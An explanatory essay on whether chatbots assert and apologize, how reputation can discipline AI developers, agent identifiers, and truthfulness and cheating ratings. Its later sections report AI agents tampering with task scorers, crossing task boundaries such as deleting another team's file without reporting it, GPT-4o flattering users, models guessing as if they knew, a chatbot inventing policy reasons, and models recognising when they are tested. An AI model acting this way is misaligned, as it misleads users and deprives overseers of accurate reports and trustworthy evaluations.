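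According to Löhr, the usual ways of holding companies responsible miss a speaker's responsibility to the particular listener. A reckless driver answers to the whole community instead. Nobody seems to owe an Alexa owner anything for what the device told her. Löhr prefers to extend the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots. The only alternative Löhr sees is to accept that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave people with no words for what chatbots do.

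The oven example depends heavily on the device continuing to learn in its owner's kitchen. A typical chatbot's weights stay fixed between updates, so its developer can't blame a wrong answer on what the model learned in a customer's home. The developer could have tested the same weights on the same question before release. It can't predict every answer, but users can still hold it responsible, just as diners complain to a restaurant about a bad oyster it couldn't have predicted.

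Companies could also close much of the gap by agreeing to take responsibility for individual statements. A more personal gap would remain. The shop can refund the woman's money, but it may be unable to tell her how the mistake happened, as her neighbor could.

### Make-believe and cooperation

Löhr's worry that people would have no words for what chatbots do may be unnecessary. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but that people treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. They can learn real facts this way. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where Crotone is. Similarly, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can imagine that somebody has answered "Ouagadougou", and so learn the capital.

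People can play such a game without being fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum attributed such reactions to delusion. Mallory thinks the secretary could have imagined that the program was listening while knowing that it wasn't.

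On this view, a customer who scolds a chatbot is still pretending, like a child who scolds a doll. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot little different from a calculator, except that it is easier to pretend with. The account also gives users no way to tell which claims to believe once they stop pretending. Picturing Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone because Italy really has that shape, and a customer needs a similar reason to think that a chatbot's answers match the shop's policy.

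Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, agrees that current models can't assert, but bases this on cooperation rather than punishment. People who assert something successfully pass on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. This takes what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Those who receive such respect in a shared project ought to return it, or they are "mooching". Almotahari maintains that nobody owes this respect to a language model, and infers that models don't show it to us. Without it, they can't cooperate in the required sense, so they can't assert.

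This account easily explains the case of the dying woman, who can want the police to find the right man even though she has nothing left to lose. It is also consistent with the existence of liars, because it requires only that a speaker be able to cooperate. The weak step is the claim that people owe models no respect in return. People who are unsure whether a model cares about their question will be equally unsure what they owe it, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

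*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. It argues that without this ability they can't understand other minds, and so can't perform speech acts such as asserting or promising. A more capable model could refute that premise by learning causal relations, but it could still have nothing that sanctions could take away.

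### Apologies

Chatbots apologize often. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a chat that began with a user telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers was wrong and had cost the user $130. Before finding out what the answer was about, Copilot replied that it was "really sorry", that the user's trust was important to it, and that it wanted to help make things right.

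Magnus and colleagues argue that apologies like this are empty. They compare such apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. Someone who apologizes fully accepts responsibility, feels regret, and commits to not doing it again, and shows this commitment by resisting later temptations. The recorded voice that apologizes for keeping callers on hold does almost none of this. A chatbot uses more words, but Magnus and colleagues think it does no better.

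Magnus and colleagues think that even a chatbot that could assert things would be unable to apologize. A speaker can state that heaters have a fourteen-day limit without thinking about itself, but to apologize for giving the wrong date, it has to recognize that it was the one who gave it. They argue that chatbots lack this self-awareness and use the word "I" because people do.

Make-believe doesn't help much with apologies either. The customer can learn something about the shop by pretending that "fourteen days" is somebody's claim, but if she pretends that "I'm sorry" expresses remorse, she learns only about a character she is imagining. Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies could be informative if it apologized more for worse mistakes and refused to apologize when it had made none.

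Between people, an apology can help repair a reputation because it exposes the speaker to further loss. A neighbor who admits his mistake and promises to check next time will look worse if he is careless again. His explanation also helps the woman decide how much of his other advice to doubt. A chatbot's explanation may make that harder to judge. In another example, a user asked a chatbot running on a Llama model for links to its sources. It answered that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it apologized and said that it didn't know the reasons for the policy and shouldn't have made those claims. The user would have understood the problem better without the first explanation.

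### Trusting a speaker and relying on an instrument

Whether a model can make assertions is a separate question from whether people can rely on its words, so a chatbot that can't assert anything may still be worth listening to. A parent can rely on a thermometer to tell whether a child has a fever, even though the thermometer asserts nothing and can't be ashamed of a wrong reading.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) explains how philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier holds that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Karen Jones adds that trust is not an attitude anyone can take toward machinery. A driver who says she trusts a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it.

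Several philosophers deny that machines can give their word but accept that people can learn from machines. Freiman cites Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". A traveler who finds out that nobody is speaking still has as good a reason as before to believe the train times. Almotahari suggests that language models might pass on knowledge the way reliable clocks do.

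To count as reliable, an instrument needs a good record on the kind of question being asked. Suppose somebody asks the shop's chatbot 200 typical questions about returns and it answers 190 correctly. Its true accuracy on such questions is probably between about 91 and 97 percent. A customer can use that figure without deciding whether the chatbot believes or asserts anything, or would mind a lower score.

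She can infer much less from the figure about other subjects. A thermometer measures one thing over a known range, while a chatbot will answer questions about returns, wiring and medicine in the same confident tone. She can go a little beyond the record with a person. Even if her neighbor has never advised her about wiring, she can reason that he would hate to be responsible for a fire and would probably say so if he didn't know. This is a practical advantage of speakers who have something to lose. She can't reason this way about a chatbot unless she has grounds to think that it cares, or that its developer trained it to be careful about wiring.

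Bell proposes that people reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, while remembering that the comparison will fail in some places. The customer can sensibly ask whether the chatbot has been right about returns before, as she would with a person, but she should not assume that it would be embarrassed to mislead her.

She should still ask who might gain from the chatbot's mistakes. If a butcher can adjust his scale, its errors may not be random, even though the scale has no interests of its own. The shop can likewise influence the chatbot, because it writes the instructions and supplies the documents. Suppose all ten wrong answers in the test overstated how long customers have to return things, which makes people readier to buy. If errors in either direction were equally likely, this would happen only about once in a thousand tests. The chatbot's accuracy would be 95 percent,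 the same as if its errors went both ways, but customers would have good reason to ask what the shop had told it to say.

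## Who carries the reputation: the chat, the model version, the brand or the deployer

Suppose customers discover that the shop's chatbot overstates how long they have to return things, and they remember it. Their distrust will make later answers more accurate only if it hurts somebody who decides what those answers will be. A neighbor who wrongly told them "sixty days" would lose their trust and also choose what to say next time, but with a chatbot, one party may get the bad reputation while another decides the answers.

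A single chat can't carry a reputation, because it ends when the customer closes the window.

A model version lasts longer than a chat, and because its weights are fixed, its record is a good guide to its future behavior as long as the shop hasn't changed the instructions or documents it gives the model. But fixed weights also prevent the version from improving in response to that record. Only the developer can train a new version, and only the shop can correct the documents or switch to another model. For a bad record to lead to either change, it has to hurt the developer or the shop, so customers have to connect it with the brand or the shop.

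The shop is the better target for errors about its own policies, since it can replace an outdated document in an afternoon. The developer matters more when the model's weights cause the error, or when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot with no shop involved.

### Discarding a bad name

People on the internet can often escape a bad record by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who faked an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and later to another.

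In their model, such moves leave everyone else worse off. Strangers meet in pairs, round after round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up how a player has behaved under a given name, but anyone can also take a new name for free.

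If names were permanent, everyone could cooperate, because a cheat's next partner would punish him. When new names are free, he can take one and return as a newcomer. The remedy is to make newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. When one player in ten leaves each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time to make taking a new name unattractive.

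The average payoff is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is about 0.95 for α = 0.1, compared with 1 if names were permanent. At α = 0.25 it falls to 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large group where a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Much of the burden falls on newcomers who have never cheated anybody.

A version name is also easy to discard, and developers regularly replace their models anyway. By this reasoning, users should distrust every new version until it has proved itself. In practice, users trust a new version because they trust the developer's brand. Honest developers then don't have to earn trust again with each release, but this is safe for users only if the failures of earlier versions also damage the brand's reputation.

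### A version that leaves before its record arrives

Suppose a developer saves $3 million by skipping work that would have made a model version more accurate. Once customers find out, they spend $1 million a month less on that version. The developer replaces it after six months and its successor after another six, and considers only those twelve months. The developer is weighing a gain against later losses, the same comparison that sets the honesty threshold in repeated dealings, except that here the losses may stop when the name changes.

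| Customers find out at the end of | Loss before the first replacement | Share of the distrust that must carry over to make skipping the work unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | $4 million | None |
| Month 4 | $2 million | One-sixth |
| Month 6 | None | One-half |
| Month 9 | None | All of it |

If customers take ten months to find out, the developer comes out ahead even if they hold everything against the successor. Releasing versions more often has a similar effect to slower discovery, because it leaves less time for a version's errors to hurt its sales. (Whether customers would notice the errors at all is a separate question.)

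Customers also have a good reason not to carry all their distrust over to a new version, since it may have fixed the problem, whereas a cheat who changes names is still the same person. If customers punished a fixed version anyway, the developer would gain less from fixing problems. Ideally they would distrust the developer's claims about its testing and judge the new version's answers by new tests, but few customers can separate these two judgments.

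### One record for many speakers

A brand outlasts its versions, but it covers many products. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, examines what happens when people know only part of a group member's record and so judge him partly by the group's past conduct. People who knew his record perfectly could ignore the group's, but if they knew nothing about individuals, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name.

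Someone who buys a car doesn't know who assembled it, so she judges the manufacturer. The manufacturer can see who does poor work and fires those workers, so the customer's distrust reaches them through the manufacturer.

Like a car manufacturer, a developer can test its model versions and withdraw bad ones. A car worker is careful partly because he expects to lose his job if he isn't, but nobody has shown that a model version answers more carefully because its developer might withdraw it. Customers' distrust therefore has to take effect through the developer's decisions about what to train and release.

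The reputational penalty for one model's errors may be too weak by the time it reaches the brand. Suppose nine-tenths of a developer's answers come from products that are wrong 5 percent of the time, and the rest come from a cheap model that is wrong 15 percent of the time. The brand's overall error rate is 6 percent, so someone who judges the brand as a whole would hardly notice the cheap model's errors and would trust that model too much.

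If reputation attaches to the deployer's name instead, the model's record is split among its deployers. If 1,000 shops use a model that gets one returns question in a hundred wrong, and each shop's chatbot answers 50 such questions a month, the model makes about 500 errors a month, but an average shop sees one every two months. Each customer blames the shop, which can't retrain the model and may not know that other shops have the same problem. The model can also be blamed for a shop's mistake, when the shop writes misleading instructions and its customers conclude that the model is dishonest.

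Tirole also found that a group can stay dishonest long after the original temptation has gone. In his main example, employers must decide whether to trust people with valuable work, but see only part of each person's record. Some people never take bribes, some always do, and the rest do when it pays. If bribes become unusually tempting for a single period, the last group takes them and damages its records, which leaves its members less reason to be honest later. Employers can't tell newcomers from everyone else, so they distrust newcomers too. Newcomers then gain little from honesty, and those who take bribes when it pays start doing so. A single bad period can make corruption permanent in this example, though Tirole doesn't prove that corruption generally rises more easily than it falls.

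Customers can barely tell apart the unbranded chatbots on shop websites, so if most of them have been unreliable, a shop that pays for a better one may gain little trust. This is less of a problem for developers with well-known brands, because people can remember which one misled them.

### Names that change hands

A name can also keep its record while the party behind it changes. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modeled firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their reputation. In his model, if customers can't see when a name changes owners, a market for names always exists, and some bad firms always buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business*, explain that a bad new owner has a particular reason to buy a reputation because, unlike a good one, it couldn't build one from scratch.

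Customers may be right to keep trusting a business even when they know it has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz use the example of a retiring German doctor who sells her practice. Patients with private insurance bring in more money but are more willing to leave. A good successor would keep them for years, whereas a bad one would lose many of them after one visit, so the good successor can afford to pay more for the practice. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also finds that customers can keep trusting a name after seeing it sold, and that competent firms can distinguish themselves by buying one.

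An unannounced model update resembles the hidden sale of a business, except that the company stays the same. A user who has learned when to believe the old version will apply those lessons to the new one, and her opinion of the model's name will reflect the errors of both. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI could still lose customers over a bad update, but users would find it harder to tell which version had misled them.

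Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is selling its assets in bankruptcy. Earlier in 2026 the company settled several lawsuits that accused its platform of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12. On December 2 it announced the result of an auction in which Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but those of users under 18 won't transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

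The name and the models would thus go to the buyer, but the old legal claims probably wouldn't. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract for the buyer's earlier bid of $10 million. The contract required the court to find that the buyer wasn't liable for users' conversations before the sale. Character.AI also made promises in it about privacy, age checks and minors, but these were to expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about safety or privacy for the period afterward. Character.AI's announcement does say the buyer is committed to maintaining high standards on both.

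This comes close to the hidden sale in Tadelis's model. Users can learn that the platform has a new owner, but the owner has no record under its own name. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until a judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The price doesn't show what the name alone was worth, since the bid also covered the models, apps and user accounts. It also doesn't show that the best owner won. In the German example, a bad doctor quickly loses the most valuable patients, but people who are attached to a character and have months of saved chats may be slow to leave a careless owner. The models may keep giving the same answers under the new owner, so the bankruptcy could punish the old company without changing what its chatbots tell people.

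### Identifiers for AI agents

Some researchers want to attach records to something more specific than a brand. Chatbots increasingly work as agents that buy things, hire other agents or phone people, often dealing with strangers who can't identify the system.

Chan and colleagues propose a two-part identifier that names a system and one instance of it. An instance is roughly one chat. The identifier would link to the system card, a list of past incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. If a scammer's agent started twenty others to make phone calls, investigators could trace all twenty back to it. A change of underlying model would require a new system identifier, and a retrained system's identifier would link to the original's, so a new version would have its own record without hiding its predecessor's.

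An attacker could falsify the identifier by altering it on the way to the listener, inventing one and attributing it to a reputable company, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures offer some protection against all three, but they can't show that the information was correct in the first place. Users could also lend an identifier to someone else, or escape the link to an earlier chat by pasting its contents into a new one.

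Identifying the instance helps in investigating an incident, but punishing somebody for it requires knowing who was responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) therefore suggests linking an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, would record the base model, its version and a human operator. If the operator moved to a new model, readers could see that the same person was now using a different one.

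One such system, ERC-8004, is already in use. It is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 until May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of which were placeholders.

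| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account. At least 98.7 percent of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers mainly by checking whether their accounts were first funded by the same source. This evidence is indirect, since strangers can share a source of funds, so the true shares of coordinated reviewers may be lower.

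A rival can also destroy a good record, because the system summarizes ratings with a simple average and allows almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each person or company instead of each account.

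Genuine ratings can mislead too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

### Registering afresh

An ERC-8004 registration is a token that its owner can sell. The blockchain shows the transfer, but not necessarily who the new owner is. An owner with a bad record can also abandon the token and register another agent.

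Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when it is profitable to steal from clients and start again under a new name. Suppose clients entrust an agent with $10,000 a month. Its operator earns a 5 percent fee, but could steal half of the money and then spend $1,000 to set up a new name. Stealing would net $4,000, compared with a fee of $500. If we ignore the cost of doing the work well, the operator will stay honest only if the old name's future earnings are worth at least $3,500 more than the new one's.

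If clients had entrusted the agent with only $2,000, the operator would gain nothing by stealing it after paying for the new name, and would do better to collect the $100 fee. A good reputation therefore gives the operator more to lose, but it also leads clients to entrust the agent with more money that the operator could steal.

One remedy is a deposit that the operator loses if it cheats. A deposit of $4,000 would remove the immediate gain from stealing the $10,000 in client money, though it would tie up honest operators' funds. Another is to limit what a new name can do. *Internet 3.0* (2025) would give new agents little influence at first unless they provided a deposit or stronger verification. *AgentValve* (2026) would cap the total that honest agents risk on a group of connected accounts, so that a cheat couldn't raise the cap by creating more accounts.

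Charging for registration is simpler, but Friedman and Resnick warn that one fee can be too high for poor participants and still too low to deter rich ones. They prefer to give each person a single lifetime identifier in each community. A trusted intermediary would check that the person hadn't already received one, then certify the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members could keep their real names private, but they couldn't escape a bad record by registering again.

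That works less well for companies, because people can create new ones whenever they like. Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. If a registry allowed one identifier per company, a company's owners could start again by forming another, so the registry would need to record who controls each company, as the judge required in that case.

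## Can buyers tell a truthful model from an untruthful one?

A lasting name makes a developer careful only if buyers notice when its models are less truthful than its competitors'. Suppose the shop is choosing between two developers' models for its chatbot, and both developers say that theirs rarely states anything false. One spent heavily on checking its training data and teaching the model to admit ignorance, and the other didn't. If the shop can't tell which is which, it won't pay more for the better model, and the careful developer has wasted its money.

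### How bad cars drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a whole market can disappear when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example is used cars. Their quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so if everyone could see the quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides.

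When buyers can't see the quality, all cars have to sell at the same price. If every car were for sale, the average quality would be 1 and buyers would pay up to 1.5. But at that price, anyone whose car is better than 1.5 keeps it. The cars still for sale have an average quality of 0.75, so they are worth 1.125 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.125, more owners withdraw, and the cars left on the market are worth about 0.84.

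The price never settles at a level where people trade. At any price p, owners offer only cars with a quality below p. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so on average they are worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Buyers would always pay a third more than that, so they buy nothing.

Nobody buys a car in this example, so nobody loses money to a cheat. Akerlof still counts the lost sales as a cost of dishonesty. That cost averages half a unit per car, because a car of average quality is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer.

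The market collapses completely only because the worst cars are worthless. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, work out what happens when even the worst product is worth something. With Akerlof's numbers, if the worst car has quality a, cars of quality up to 3a will sell. So an inspector who kept every car of quality below 2/3 off the market would bring all the others back and recover eight-ninths of the value lost to dishonesty.

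Streb and Torrens's model also includes sellers who dislike lying so much that they would never describe a bad product as a good one. Even a large share of such sellers doesn't make trade more likely unless buyers can trace where a product came from. Otherwise, a dishonest trader can buy an honestly described lemon cheaply and resell it as a good car.

### Why a language model is not a used car

The owners in Akerlof's used-car market don't choose the quality of their cars, but a developer decides how truthful its model will be. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, where one side can act at the other's expense without the other seeing it.

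*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case of this in how companies charge for models. Customers pay per token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and the company could bill for four by claiming that the model had split the word differently. The customer gets the same word either way, so can't tell. The paper also mentions research on companies that might charge for one model and run a cheaper one. A shop that had chosen the more truthful model then couldn't tell that its customers were talking to another, which is the traceability problem again.

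Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so a good test of that version is informative for everyone who uses it. This is one advantage models have over used cars, since a mechanic who inspects one car learns little about the next.

A buyer finds out fairly soon whether a car runs, but many of a chatbot's answers are credence goods, meaning products whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. The woman with the heater learned the truth at the returns desk on day twenty. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an herbal tea will shorten her cold may never learn whether the answer was right, because she gets better either way. People who take bad tax advice may not find out for years, and by then they may not remember where they got it. A developer that skimped on answers like these would get few complaints.

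### Why honesty has to be profitable

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes ideal conditions for reputation to work. When a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never forgets. The paper also assumes that firms care only about money.

Reputation can fail even then. Competition tends to push the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. A firm that sells at cost earns nothing from staying in business, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by selling a bad product at the good product's price. In the earlier inequality for repeated dealings, L was the speaker's loss in every later round, which could make a lie worth avoiding. Klein and Leffler point out that L may be zero in a competitive market.

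Honest firms therefore need to earn a premium, which is a price somewhat above cost. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived how large it has to be. Suppose a developer can save s per period by skimping on truthfulness, and customers notice after n periods. If it skimps, it gains s in each of those periods and then loses the premium forever. With an interest rate of r, honesty pays only if the premium is at least

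s((1 + r)^n − 1).

If s = 4 and r = 5 percent, the premium must be 0.2 when customers notice after one period and about 2.5 when they notice after ten.

For credence goods, it is more realistic to assume that customers have some chance of noticing in each period and might never notice. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the work, also covers this case. The premium is then rs divided by the chance of noticing in each period.

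| When customers notice the skimping | Lowest premium that makes honesty pay (s = 4, r = 5%) |
|---|---|
| After 1 period | 0.2 |
| After 10 periods | 2.5 |
| With a 1 in 10 chance each period | 2 |
| With a 1 in 100 chance each period | 20 |

In the last row, customers would have to pay an extra 20 per period for care that costs the developer 4. Hardly anyone would pay that, so reputation probably can't get developers to take much care over answers that people almost never check.

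The premium also explains how an honest newcomer gets started. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has no record, so it has to sell a good product at the price of a bad one until customers find out how good it is. If they find out after one period, the firm loses 4 at first and then earns 0.2 per period. At 5 percent interest, those earnings are worth exactly 4, so the premium repays the firm for building its reputation and is not pure profit.

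Klein and Leffler add that the relevant comparison is between the price and the costs a firm could recover by closing down. A developer can't recover most of what it spends on training a model or advertising its brand, so one that has spent a great deal can have a lot to lose from customers' distrust even if it has never made a profit. But many people use chatbots for free, and when they leave, the developer loses only what it might have earned from showing them ads or selling them a subscription later.

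Buyers should be suspicious of a price too low to make honesty worthwhile, but they can't conclude that an expensive model is truthful. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same overall score for ability, although a typical task cost $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra. The Claude model used almost three times as many tokens per task, which has no obvious connection to truthfulness.

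### What two current ratings measure

A public rating can partly make up for what buyers can't see. If the rating reveals skimping after one period instead of ten, the necessary premium falls from 2.5 to 0.2. Two ratings from late 2026 deal with topics close to truthfulness, but they measure different things and rank the leading developers in nearly opposite orders.

Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, as a percentage of all those it didn't answer correctly. The rate would be 0 percent for a model that always admitted ignorance and 100 percent for one that never did. GPT-6 Astra scored 51 percent, much better than the 92 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer figures in the table below come from later Artificial Analysis posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is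 the new #1...* in October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* in November.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

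| | Guesses wrongly when it doesn't know (Artificial Analysis) | Cheats on tasks (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 4% (Argon), 11% (Carbon) | 8.0% to 19.5% |

The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at their maximum effort setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at a lower one, and because Gray Swan's figures are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But some gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Faisal reports cheating rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

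The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a low rate doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers six wrongly and declines four. Its hallucination rate is 60 percent, or six of the ten questions it didn't get right, but only 6 percent of its answers are false. Another model answers 50 correctly, answers five wrongly and declines 45. Its rate is only 10 percent, but 9 percent of its answers are false. A shop would want to know both figures, and above all how the model does on questions about returns.

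Neither rating measures lying. A wrong answer to a factual question may be an honest mistake, and a tester would need evidence of what the model internally represented as true to show otherwise. Stating a guess as if it were knowledge comes closer to dishonesty, because it misleads the listener about how much the speaker knows. Gray Swan's figure concerns what agents do more than what they say. An agent that deletes someone else's file hasn't said anything false, though it may mislead the person it works for if it doesn't report the deletion.

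Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran tests that come a little closer to measuring honesty. It counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly banned. Another model searched the records for such cases and probably missed some, so the institute treats its figures as minimums. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. These answers can be compared with a record of what the models did. But a model might describe its actions accurately and still deny that they broke the rules, which would be a disagreement about the rules rather than a lie.

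### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests of knowledge give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one percent chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages developers to build models that guess.

OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On a set of hard factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard showing only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, though it made nearly three times as many false statements. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini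 would score −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model with a 75 percent chance of being right would expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining. If its chance of being right is lower, it scores better on average by saying that it doesn't know.

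Artificial Analysis's test already penalizes wrong answers. But as long as buyers look mainly at accuracy, a model that says when it doesn't know will seem like a worse product. This discourages developers from offering a kind of honesty that customers would appreciate.

### Votes that reward agreeable answers

Some ratings come from users instead of a list of correct answers. User ratings suit questions of taste, but people who ask a chatbot something usually don't know the answer, so they can't reward a response for being true. They can tell whether it was clear, pleasant and what they hoped to hear.

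In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

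Before the release, automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a limited trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The company relied on the favorable numbers and released the update.

The episode is probably the best case of public complaints getting a model corrected quickly. But flattery is easy to notice and funny enough to share, unlike a wrong date in an answer about returns. The complaints also had to outweigh favorable ratings from other users, who judged one answer at a time and may have enjoyed the compliments.

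A few months later, public pressure pushed the other way. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less inclined to flatter and less likely to make factual errors. So many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. The protest suggests that greater truthfulness wasn't enough to make up for losing a model they liked. It doesn't show that they wanted to hear falsehoods, since their reasons included the old model's warmth and the habits they had built around it.

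### Tests that a developer or a model can game

A developer can also choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena was for some time the best-known ranking of models. Its visitors put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few large developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

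This can raise a score without improving the model. If the 27 variants were equally good and luck typically moved each measured score about 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that tested only one variant would get no such boost. The ranking's operators disputed some of the criticism and said that testing before release helped developers find the variant users preferred.

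Meta's high ranking also belonged to a Llama 4 variant that nobody could get. It was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower.

Developers can also train models on test questions that have leaked or that anybody can look up, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. But this means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, and they have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer.

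Private questions don't help if the model can tell that it is taking a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best of these 2025 models would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

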